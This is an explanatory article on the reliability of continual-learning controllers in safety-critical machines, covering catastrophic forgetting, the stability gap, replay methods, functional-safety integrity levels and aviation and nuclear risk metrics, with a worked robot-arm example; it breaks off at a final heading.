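# Reliability requirements for continual learners in safety-critical machines

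## What a continual learner is, and what safety-critical use demands

A continual learner is a machine-learning model that keeps learning from a changing stream of data. Most models train once on a fixed dataset and stop learning before release. A safety-critical machine is one whose failure can injure or kill someone, such as an aircraft, a car or an industrial robot. A continual learner in charge of such a machine could adapt as the machine and its surroundings change. But a model that is still learning can get worse before it gets better, and the engineers who approve dangerous machines use concepts developed for valves, brakes and relays.

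The terms used for continual learning and for safety-critical systems both apply, for example, to a robot arm that packs goods next to human workers and updates its own controller every 100 operating hours.

### How a network learns, and how it forgets

The arm's controller is a neural network, a large formula that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and learning means changing those numbers. A training program feeds the network a small batch of examples and computes a loss L, which measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and moves them a short step the opposite way:

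θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ represents the parameters and η the learning rate, which scales the step. Each step is a gradient update, and training consists of many of them.

The loss covers only the examples in the batch. This does no harm when batches come in shuffled order from one fixed collection, because every kind of example soon recurs. A continual learner, however, gets its data in the order it arrives. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) follows the usual convention of dividing this stream into tasks, stretches within which the statistics of the data stay the same. For the arm, a task might be one product line. Suppose it packs light cartons all spring and then switches to iron fittings. Every update now pushes the parameters towards a firmer grip and more torque. The loss no longer covers cartons, but the updates change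 the same parameters that handled them. When the cartons return, the arm crushes them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Ideally the learner would minimise the sum of its losses over every task so far, but it has only the current task's data. Experience replay approximates the full sum with little extra computation. The learner keeps a small store of old examples and fills each new batch partly from the stream and partly from the store, so cartons still contribute to the loss during the months of iron fittings. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on reinitialising network weights, lists two families of alternatives to replay: methods that limit how far an update may move the parameters, and architectures that set aside separate parameters for each task.

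All of these methods have to balance stability, the preservation of old skills, against plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. A network whose weights barely change will keep its carton skills but never learn to lift iron. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this dilemma to work by Carpenter and Grossberg in 1987. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers, who concluded that a model's size and prior training fundamentally alter the trade-off, and that nobody yet knows when size alone is enough to prevent forgetting. Replay doesn't fully solve the problem either. De Lange and colleagues found that even with replay, performance on old tasks can fall sharply when a new task begins and then recover, a drop they named the stability gap.

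### Three ways to keep a model up to date

A **frozen model** keeps the same parameters from one approved release to the next, so the model that runs is the one the engineers tested. Its performance can still change, because the machine around it keeps changing. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) describes how motors heat up and supply voltage sags until the same command produces a weaker or later motion. It also cites the developers of one robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, who saw success on two-armed tasks drop sharply within weeks and blamed wear in a few joints.

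A frozen model can still respond to such changes if it receives the right measurements. Sagar and Senanayake train a small correcting network in advance, which reads motor temperature, current and voltage and adjusts each command before it reaches the motors. The network's parameters stay fixed during use. In a simulated test where the motors degraded differently from what the training had assumed, success rose from 25.6% to 31.8%, though a simple formula that inverts the assumed degradation reached 30.6%. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives the controller a reading of each joint's health, and reports success rates 5.9 to 15.2 percentage points higher on simulated arm tasks with degraded joints. This approach seems underrated, but somebody has to foresee the change and fit a sensor for it.

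With **periodic retraining**, engineers collect data from machines in the field, train a new version away from the machine, test it and release it. The model is frozen between releases. Most software is already updated this way. Participants in the October 2025 seminar objected that retraining from scratch whenever new data arrive is unsustainable, but they had in mind foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and image tools. An arm's controller may be small enough to retrain with little compute, in which case the main drawbacks are more likely to be the testing and the delay.

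**Online learning** changes the parameters while the outputs are driving the machine. The arm is an online learner rather than a periodically retrained one, even though it updates only every 100 hours, because it computes its new parameters from its own recent work and starts using them without an engineer releasing them.

### Why anyone wants a machine that learns in service

Robots can change between software releases. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) sorts these changes into gradual drifts, passing fluctuations and abrupt shifts. A good learner should follow lasting changes and ignore fluctuations, which is hard because the two can look alike at first. The paper's test flights used real four-rotor drones carrying payloads that swung or dropped off in mid-air.

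Retraining that takes weeks is too slow for a drone that has just picked up a parcel. Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, give perhaps the clearest demonstration of adapting to a changed payload. They trained a network in simulation to predict how a one-kilogram drone moves, put it on a real drone, and strapped on another 350 grams. Without adaptation, the drone flew below its commanded height. With adaptation, the on-board computer kept refitting 100 numbers, about 1% of the network's weights, and the drone reached the correct height in about seven seconds. Adaptation also reduced the typical position error on a figure-of-eight course from 13.6 to 10.7 centimetres.

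New hardware creates the same need. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) tests a walking robot with two different arms, each mounted in three positions. The walking controller stays frozen while a separate model learns during operation to correct for the altered balance. With this correction, tracking errors stayed between 1 and 2 centimetres in all six arrangements, compared with 4 to 10 centimetres without it.

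The remaining motive is personal fit, and here forgetting appears in a device worn on the body. Song and Kang (2026), in *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay*, built a motorised hip brace that helps its wearer walk. A network estimates how far through a stride the wearer is, and the controller uses that estimate to apply up to 22 newton-metres of torque. People who have had a stroke walk very differently from the healthy walkers in the training data, and from each other. So at every third heel strike, the device updates the network's last layer using the wearer's two most recent strides, and the new parameters reach the controller about a second and a half later.

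Nine healthy volunteers wore a knee brace and stepped to a metronome to imitate a stroke patient's gait. They walked for 30 seconds at each of six combinations of speed and slope, then for five minutes at one of them, and then returned to the other five. Without replay, the five minutes degraded what the system had learned earlier, and its stride estimate was off by an average of 8.0% of a stride. Replaying up to four stored samples at each update reduced that error to 4.9%, and reduced the error in the commanded torque from 1.18 to 0.84 newton-metres. Song and Kang designed an elaborate scheme for choosing which samples to keep, but in a small comparison with three walkers, stores filled at random did about as well. The scheme helped only over longer periods. In a three-hour simulation, samples of the current gait gradually replaced those of earlier gaits in the random stores.

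This is encouraging, but the learner is not yet ready for a patient walking on a pavement. It trained on heel-strike times from the treadmill's force plates, which a pavement does not have.

All three of these 2026 systems keep most of what they learned beforehand fixed and update only a small part. This is sensible, but a small share of the parameters can still have a large influence. The brace's last layer, for example, has far fewer parameters than the rest of its network, yet every push depends on it.

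### What safety engineers ask for

Safety engineering starts with hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. For the arm, one hazard is moving fast while a worker's hand is within reach. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how bad and how likely each one is, and specify safety functions to keep the risk tolerable, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on those functions working correctly.

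The arm's stop function is meant to bring it to a safe state, a condition the machine can enter to avoid harm. For the arm, that mostly means standing still, although a stationary arm can still pin somebody against a table. In the lecture slides *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand notes that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop and wait for help, so a learner that flies one has far fewer safe fallbacks than a learner that packs boxes.

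A failure is dangerous if it could put the safety system in a hazardous state or leave it unable to act. The dangerous failure rate is the expected number of such failures per hour of operation. Rausand also distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part, from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake and can be removed only by changing the design or process. Software errors are systematic, and a drop in performance after a learning update seems to be too, since repeating the same update on the same data would reproduce it. But a one-time design correction is poorly suited to such drops because a continual learner changes part of its own design at each update.

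The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists related sector standards, including ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62061 for machinery. A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. According to a catalogue entry for the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, and that part's scope now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence.

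IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that run continuously or are needed more than about once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The right-hand column shows that range in years of non-stop running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
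| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The lenient end of SIL 2 permits one dangerous failure per million hours, in which time the arm would go through 10,000 updates. These bands apply to the safety function and to the sensors, logic and brakes that carry it out, but not automatically to the controller that does the packing. Whether the learner has to meet a band depends on whether something else reliably keeps its mistakes from harming the worker.

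Airliners face a stricter limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes, sets a maximum average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour for any catastrophic failure condition. Such a condition would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, though people often quote it as the target for the whole aircraft.

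The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition rests on rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's own systems, which gave one in ten million. Later they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA warns that this number is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. It also asks applicants to show that no single failure leads to catastrophe. That would be very hard to reconcile with a learned flight controller if a bad update could reach every copy at once.

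Nobody can observe a billion hours before a first flight, so the demonstration rests largely on argument. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out the hazards, what controls each one, and the tests and analyses that support those claims. In certification, an authority or an independent body examines the evidence and approves the product.

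Under the FAA's guidance, the safety demonstration behind that approval holds only if the aeroplane matches its "approved type design" and its operators and mechanics follow approved procedures. The approved design is fixed down to the software version, so a continual learner stops matching it at the first update. Any modification requires at least an assessment of its effect on the existing safety analysis, which can range from one sentence to a whole new plan. Under a similar rule, an arm running round the clock would need some 88 assessments a year, and Song and Kang's hip brace, which updated at least 72 times in five minutes of walking, would need one for each update.

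## How performance falls and recovers when learning resumes

For years, researchers tested continual learners only at the end of each task. De Lange and colleagues found the stability gap by testing theirs after every gradient update.

Most of the experiments used standard image collections, divided into tasks by category. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network learned 0 and 1 in the first task, 2 and 3 in the second, and so on. Each task lasted about 500 updates, and the network replayed old digits from a store of 2,000 images. Despite this replay, accuracy on the old digits fell sharply within the first few updates of a new task and then partly recovered.

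Testing only at the end of a task can miss drops in accuracy, because the learner has had the most time to recover by then. On the digits, the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 73.0% when the researchers tested after every update, but 91.3% when they tested after every hundredth update. They also used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version of that experiment, the learner processed each new image only once. Its average accuracy was 41.8% at the end, but accuracy on every earlier task had fallen to zero at some point. A test with spoken words showed the same drops.

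The drop is larger when the tasks differ more. In one experiment, every task contained all ten digits, but each new task rotated them further. When the rotation per task rose from 10 to 80 degrees, the final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points, while the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Final accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far a learner's accuracy on earlier tasks will drop after a large change.

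### Damage first, then relearning

De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into two parts:

∇L = α ∇L_plasticity + (1 − α) ∇L_stability

The plasticity part comes from the loss on the new task. The stability part comes from whatever the method uses to protect the old tasks. A weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. When a new task begins, the stability part is close to zero, so its weight has little effect.

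With replay, the stability part is the gradient of the loss on the stored examples. The network has just finished learning those examples, so their loss has stopped falling and its gradient is near zero. The first updates therefore follow the new task almost alone. They change parameters that the old task depends on, and the loss on the stored examples rises. Its gradient becomes large enough to counteract the new task's gradient only after this rise, and the network then relearns what it lost. The researchers measured the stability part during training on the digits and saw this pattern, with a small gradient just after each switch.

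The same reasoning applies to three methods that store no old examples, all of which showed the drop. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) penalise the squared distance of each parameter from its old value, with the most weight on the parameters the old tasks rely on. At the start of a new task this distance is zero, so the penalty's gradient is zero too. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises differences between the outputs of the current network and those of a copy saved before the switch. The two networks are identical before the first update, so this penalty's gradient is also zero.

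These methods act much like a bowl with a marble at the bottom, which exerts no sideways force on the marble until something has moved it. They preserve old skills at least partly by repairing them after damage, so their protection is weaker than their names suggest.

A more recent paper, *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026), measures how much of the damage fits this picture. Suppose an update moves the parameters by a small amount δ. The old loss then changes by approximately

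g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the old task's leftover gradient and H describes the curvature of its loss, meaning how steeply the bowl rises around the marble. When the old task was well learned, its leftover gradient was only 2–7% of the new task's, and most of the damage came from curvature. When the old task was only half learned, the slope term could dominate: in one set of tests it caused 57% of the damage. The account of De Lange and colleagues therefore seems to apply best to skills that a network has learned thoroughly. Those are the skills that a safety-critical machine would have when it entered service.

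Gradient episodic memory (GEM) fits the account badly. Like replay, GEM stores old examples, but it uses them only to check the direction of each update. If the gradient for the new task points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient for an old one, GEM replaces it with the closest gradient that passes the check. Because only the angle matters, a tiny old gradient should protect as well as a large one, so GEM should have had a smaller gap than replay, but its gap was considerably larger. On the digits, GEM's corrections were often large just after a switch, when under the account there should be almost none, although at two switches they then fell to nearly zero for a few updates. De Lange and colleagues left the matter open. One plausible reason is that the angle check deals only with the slope term, whereas most of the damage to a well-learned skill comes from curvature.

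### An illustration with two parameters

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. A model has just two parameters, x and y. Its old task has the loss x²/2, and its new task has the loss 10(x + y − 1)²/2. The model starts at (0, 0), where the old loss is zero, and then learns both tasks together by gradient descent on the sum of the two losses. With very small steps, the parameters change at these rates:

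dx/dt = −x − 10(x + y − 1)

dy/dt = −10(x + y − 1)

Nothing forces the two tasks into conflict. At (0, 1) both losses are zero, and the model could get there by raising y and leaving x alone. Gradient descent does something else:

| Time | x | y | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.048 | 0.70 |
| 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
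| 5 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

At time 0 the old loss has zero gradient. Raising x or y reduces the new loss equally fast, so the two rise together, and x peaks at about 0.45 at time 0.19, when the gradients of the old and new losses with respect to x cancel. Performance on the old task is worst at this point, although the new loss has already fallen by more than 99%.

Recovery is far slower. The new loss now holds the model close to the line x + y = 1, so x can fall only if y rises by nearly the same amount. The old loss acts on x alone, and only about half of its pull works along that line. As a result, x shrinks at a rate of about 0.49 per unit of time, whereas the early rise is governed by a rate of about 20.5. In full,

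x(t) ≈ 0.5 (e^(−0.49t) − e^(−20.5t))

and x needs about 25 times as long to fall to a tenth of its peak as it took to reach the peak.

Gradient descent with small steps guarantees that the sum of the losses falls the whole time, but not that each loss does. The drop doesn't depend on the new loss being ten times as steep. Without the factor of 10, x still climbs to about 0.27, because the gradient of the old loss is still zero at the start.

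### Storing all the old data does not remove the drop

Replay uses only a sample of past data, but keeping all of it does not necessarily prevent accuracy from dropping when a new task begins. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network in each new task on all the data from that task and every earlier one, which is called joint training. They used photographs in 20 broad categories, with different kinds of object from each category in each of five tasks. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began.

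De Lange and colleagues had found something similar on the digits. The gap persisted even when the learner stored every example, although the drop was somewhat smaller. A larger store mainly improved the recovery. Storing data from every carton it has packed would therefore help the robot arm regain its old grip, but the arm might still crush a few cartons in the meantime.

Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, also removed the change of task. They split a photograph collection at random into two halves, trained a network on one half, and then continued training on both, so the categories and statistics stayed the same throughout. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on held-out test images fell from 89% to 74%. On CIFAR-100, a related set with ten times as many categories, it fell from 65% to 38%. Accuracy took roughly 3,500 to 4,500 updates to return consistently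 above its old level. When training continued without access to the first half, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 20%.

This result rules out some explanations. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, reported abrupt drops under replay before the phenomenon had a name. They found that the network initially represents examples of a new category much like those of old categories, and that training then shifts the old representations away. That may well happen when new categories arrive, but Kamath and colleagues added none. The gradient account can fit if, after about 100 passes over the first half of the data, the network makes few errors on it, as is probable, so that the unfamiliar half supplies most of the gradient. Kamath and colleagues don't commit to a cause and say the mechanism is a subject of lively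 debate.

Hess and colleagues concluded more generally that researchers had concentrated on what a continual learner should optimise, trying to get ever closer to the sum of all losses, when how it optimises that sum matters too. They argued from earlier work on the geometry of loss functions that a path with low loss on the old tasks probably runs from the old solution to the joint one. Kamath and colleagues then found such a path in their own setting. They blended the parameters from before and after the second round of training in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the two networks, and the loss stayed low all along it. Training, however, went through a region of high loss, and each early update reduced the error on the current batch of images but raised it on the test images.

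Knowing that a good path exists does not ensure that training will follow it. Hess and colleagues suspected that GEM had done badly because it optimised only the new task's loss, so they applied GEM's angle check to the joint loss. In preregistered experiments, this helped a little with rotated digits but often did harm with photographs. A variant of GEM that needs less computation made no real difference. GEM's large gap therefore still lacks a well-supported explanation.

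### What makes the drop larger or smaller

How far accuracy drops when learning resumes depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. Momentum adds a running total of recent gradients, which speeds up training but keeps the parameters moving in their previous direction for a while. Adam, a widely used optimiser, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) compared all three with full access to old data. On the split digits, the average drop relative to the accuracy before each switch was 27% with momentum, 28% with Adam and 3% with plain gradient descent. At the first switch, from two digits to four, the relative drop was 88% with Adam and 10%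 with plain gradient descent.

Momentum explains only part of the drop. Performance still fell by an average of 24% on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent, and on one version of CIFAR-100 the three optimisers did about equally badly. Clearing the accumulated momentum at each switch nearly halved the drop on CIFAR-10, barely changed it on the digits, and made Adam worse on a harder set of photographs. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also found that the curvature of the old loss rose after the first switch on the digits under every optimiser they tried. With higher curvature, a given parameter change does more damage to performance on the old task.

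Much of the visible loss seems to arise in the network's final layer, which turns internal features into a choice of category. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) kept the rest of the trained network but replaced this layer with a classifier that averages the features of known examples in each category and picks the category with the nearest average. When the classifier could draw on all past training data, the drop on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks shrank from 54% to 14%, and across four benchmarks it was two to four times smaller. The features had evidently survived much better than the standard layer's ability to use them, which may also help explain how a network can recover.

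This is a concern for devices such as Song and Kang's hip brace, which keep the earlier layers fixed and update only the last one. Fixing the earlier layers protects the features, but the updates change the part of the network that Łapacz and colleagues found most fragile. The comparison is loose because the brace estimates a continuous quantity and never has to add a new category.

Large networks can also get worse at first when training resumes. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) continued training a language model with three billion parameters on 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of medical text. Its average score on medical questions fell over the first five billion tokens, then rose above where it had started. The model got steadily better at predicting medical text throughout, so it was learning the subject even while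 its answers got worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the new training at first damaged its general ability to follow instructions, and its scores on general tests did follow the same V-shaped curve. However, they apply the gradient account more loosely than the original work did, because their training had no separate term to protect old skills and they inferred a weak stability gradient from how much different layers had changed.

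The gap is not clear in every setting. Hess and colleagues repeated their photograph experiments with small batches and a low learning rate, showing each new image only once, and saw little or no drop at most task switches. Perhaps the network had not learned the old tasks well enough for their gradients to vanish, though the smaller steps could also be responsible. The gap is common, but nobody can yet predict its depth for a given learner from first principles.

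### The drop in learned control

These experiments all used networks that label images or sounds, or answer questions. A controller like the arm's might learn by reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. The learner's actions affect its training data, so results from image labelling may not apply. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, November 2026) reported the first direct search for the gap in this setting.

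The researchers used two standard simulations. In CartPole, the learner keeps a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. InvertedPendulum is similar, but the learner also chooses how hard to push, on a continuous scale. Both simulations describe the cart and pole with four numbers. To create three tasks from each simulation, they applied a different random rotation or reflection to those numbers for each task. This loses no information and leaves the physics, actions and rewards unchanged, but the learner has to interpret its sensors in a new way for each task. Three more inputs identify the current task.

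The study tested four algorithms, two on each simulation. On CartPole, DQN learns to predict the future reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction, while SAC-D trains one network to choose actions and others to judge them. On InvertedPendulum, DDPG and SAC also train separate networks for acting and judging. All four algorithms kept gathering experience from every task introduced so far, and each update drew equally on those tasks.

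Pusch and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each algorithm and then ran it with 50 new random seeds, so each run had different starting parameters and differently scrambled sensors. During the first 30,000 steps of each task, they paused every 15 steps to test the learner on all tasks, averaging the reward over 15 attempts. After that, they tested every 250 steps.

All four algorithms showed a sharp, substantial drop in reward on earlier tasks after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. In these simulations, a lower reward means that the pole fell sooner. At each switch, the researchers had emptied the stored experience, collected fresh experience from every task, and reset the optimiser, any of which might have caused the drops. But the drops remained when the researchers kept the stored experience and the optimiser's state. They also remained when the researchers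 reset the settings that control how much the learner explores, and when they left the best and worst runs out of the average.

The published curves are averages over the 50 runs, which can reach their low points at different times. The lowest point of an average curve is therefore often higher, and never lower, than the average of the individual low points. A typical run may well have dropped lower than the curve shows.

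The researchers then tested whether the learners had to pass through bad parameters. For each run, they took the parameters saved at the end of each task, drew straight lines between them, and measured performance on the first task along each line. With SAC and SAC-D, performance along the lines stayed close to that of the saved networks, although training had produced pronounced drops. Good intermediate controllers therefore existed, but training did not pass through them. With DDPG, performance also dipped along the lines, but less than it had during training. DQN was the only learner whose line was no safer than its training path. A curved path might still be safe for DQN, but the researchers did not look for one.

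For three of the four algorithms, performance dropped further along the path taken through the parameters than it would have along a straight line. This matches what Kamath and colleagues found with photographs, and is a reason to doubt that a better objective alone will protect a controller from such drops while it learns.

The study's conditions differ greatly from those in a factory. Both simulations are simple, with four-number states and small networks, and a falling pole has no safety consequences. The changes between tasks are also artificial. The closest real equivalent would be an arm with mixed-up sensor wiring, whereas a switch from cartons to iron fittings changes the weight and friction but not the sensors. Pusch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out many kinds of task change. The results show that the gap can occur in learned control, but not how far performance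 would drop on a real arm.

### Permanent forgetting and the loss of ability to learn

The stability gap differs from catastrophic forgetting mainly in that the lost accuracy recovers. De Lange and colleagues also tested a network with no protection for old tasks. On the digits, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero, as it can in a deep stability gap, but stayed there, and the final average over all five tasks was 19.5%. The first few updates may look alike in the two cases, and only continued training shows whether the skill will return. Anyone deciding during the drop whether to leave the machine running may therefore be unable to tell which case they are seeing.

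Catastrophic forgetting and the stability gap also have different causes. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues attribute catastrophic forgetting to a poor approximation of the joint loss, which makes training settle at a point that is bad for the old tasks. The stability gap comes from the route training takes, even when the point it reaches may be good. In practice the two often overlap. With only 1,000 stored examples on the harder photograph sets, the lasting drop in performance could exceed the temporary one, and the researchers needed larger stores to see the gap clearly. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also treats the temporary drop as separate from final forgetting, and reports that phasing in the new data makes the temporary drop much smaller.

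A good result on lasting forgetting does not ensure a good result on temporary drops in performance, or vice versa. De Lange and colleagues compared the steepness of the temporary drop with the amount of lasting forgetting for each task. The correlation was 0.86 on the digits and 0.61 on a harder set of photographs, but −0.37 on CIFAR-10, where an engineer who measured only lasting forgetting would have learned little about the drops.

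Loss of plasticity is a separate problem that develops more slowly than the stability gap. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes it as the accumulated effect of earlier learning, which leaves a learner less and less able to adapt to new situations. A robot arm with this problem might still pack cartons perfectly after years in service but fail to learn a new product line. The stability gap degrades old skills within a few updates, so a test designed for one problem can easily miss the other.

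The same paper describes a case that is easy to mistake for forgetting, in which a learner keeps an ability but fails to recognise when it applies. The arm might still have its gentle carton grip but use the iron-fitting grip because it has misidentified the product. More replay of carton packing might do little to help, since the arm lacks a reliable way to tell the two products apart.

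## When a short drop outweighs a better average

A learner can lose most of its skill for a few minutes and still have excellent average performance. Whether those minutes matter depends on how much harm they add. Image and pole-balancing experiments measure accuracy and reward, which have to be converted into estimates of harm.

### From a performance curve to expected harm

Let λ(t) be the dangerous failure rate at time t, in failures per hour. It depends on how often people are exposed to danger as well as on the controller's accuracy. Suppose workers reach into the arm's space ten times an hour, and the arm makes a dangerous movement on one in 10,000 of those occasions. Then λ is 10⁻³ per hour. If the arm also dropped a third of its cartons, λ would not rise as long as nobody was underneath.

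Aviation engineers estimate such rates one step at a time. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft guide to judging faults in airliners already in service, works through an invented fault in an entertainment control box. A part short-circuits about once per million flight hours. One short circuit in nine burns through the case, an estimated one burn-through in 20 starts an uncontrollable fire, and nine in ten such fires bring down the aeroplane. Multiplying these figures gives about five crashes per billion flight hours. A drop in a learner's accuracy affects only some of the steps in such a calculation, so a fall from 90% to 45% might multiply λ by a thousand or leave it unchanged.

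Once λ(t) is known, the expected number of dangerous failures over T hours is the area under its curve:

N(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

To get the chance of no failure, divide the T hours into short slices of length Δt. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − λ(t)Δt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches

P(no failure) = exp(−N(T))

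This assumes that a failure in one slice does not change the chance of a failure in another, except in ways that λ(t) already covers. When N is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to N.

Engineers often multiply a constant failure rate by the hours of use instead of integrating the rate over time. In the draft handbook, the FAA calls this inappropriate for parts that wear out, because their risk changes with age. A continual learner's failure rate also changes, but it jumps after an update and then falls again, so a rate measured between updates misses the jump.

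### The arm, frozen and learning

The following rates for the arm are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic clear. With a frozen controller, the arm fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. With the learner, the rate is usually lower, at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the learner updates every 100 hours, and after each update the rate rises to 10⁻³ per hour for ten minutes before the learner recovers.

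Over one 100-hour cycle, the expected number of failures is

(1/6 × 10⁻³) + (99.83 × 2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1.69 × 10⁻⁴

or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is some 34 times the frozen controller's rate, although the drops fill only 0.17% of the time. The next table also shows a learner whose drop is just as deep but lasts one second.

| Controller | Average failures per hour | Expected failures, 1,000 arms for a year |
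|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.44 |
| Learner, ten-minute drop | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 14.8 |
| Learner, one-second drop | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.20 |

Nearly 99% of the second controller's expected failures occur during its drops, so even if it never failed the rest of the time, it would still be 33 times as dangerous as the frozen one. But with the one-second drop, learning cuts the danger by more than half.

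Between updates, the learner avoids 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle. At 10⁻³ failures per hour, the drop cancels that gain in about 11 seconds. A ten-minute drop would break even only if the failure rate during it stayed below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or if the arm updated no more than once every 5,600 hours, roughly eight months.

A network might not recover within eleven seconds. In the experiment that split a photograph collection in two, accuracy recovered after roughly 4,000 updates. That would take four seconds at 1,000 updates a second, or 40 seconds at 100 updates a second. If every intermediate version of the network controlled the arm, whether learning made the arm safer could depend on how fast the computer ran the updates.

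### Limits on the area and limits on the peak

Nuclear engineers already score a temporary rise in risk by multiplying its size by its duration. Operators sometimes run a reactor with a piece of safety equipment out of service, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, limits how long they may do so. In the 2011 edition of its guide to changing those limits, the score is the extra rate of core damage while the equipment is out, multiplied by the length of the outage. The NRC counts a score below 10⁻⁶ as small for a single outage. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) has since replaced that edition.

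Scored this way, each ten-minute drop adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ expected failures and each one-second drop adds 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. The 10⁻⁶ limit doesn't carry over to the arm, since a crushed hand is a very different harm from a melted reactor core. A limit per drop wouldn't be enough either, because the arm has about 88 drops a year. The NRC faces the same difficulty, because its rules typically don't restrict how often a plant may enter such a state. It also judges permanent changes by their effect on the plant's total risk.

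The FAA's draft handbook has guidelines for both total risk and peak risk. One covers the total deaths expected across a fleet over its remaining life, and others cover the risk to one person per flight hour. For parts that wear out, the analyst uses the highest rate expected in the period rather than the average. An airliner should not carry paying passengers "for any period" if the risk exceeds 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A fault can meet one kind of guideline but exceed the other. The control-box fault, for example, is well within the individual guideline but exceeds the fleet guideline because 335 aeroplanes would fly with it for 33 years.

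The one-second learner, by contrast, does less than half as much total harm as the frozen arm. But if one in ten of its dangerous failures killed someone, the risk of death during the drop would be 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the FAA's ceiling. Rejecting this learner would still be hard to justify if engineers knew exactly how deep and how long the drop would be, but they would not. A drop that usually lasts one second might sometimes last ten minutes. If 5% of drops did, the average drop would last 31 seconds, almost three times the break-even length. A ceiling on the peak risk gives some protection against misjudging the drop's length. It also protects a worker who always happens to be on shift when the arm updates.

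The FAA reached a similar conclusion about hidden failures. Some air disasters require two failures, and the first may go unnoticed for many flights. On those flights, a single further failure would be fatal, even if the average risk across all flights is low. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for new airliner designs, therefore also limits the probability of catastrophe once the hidden failure is present. An unnoticed drop puts the arm in a comparable state, where the worker's safety may depend entirely on the stop function.

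### Does the worst moment really deserve more weight?

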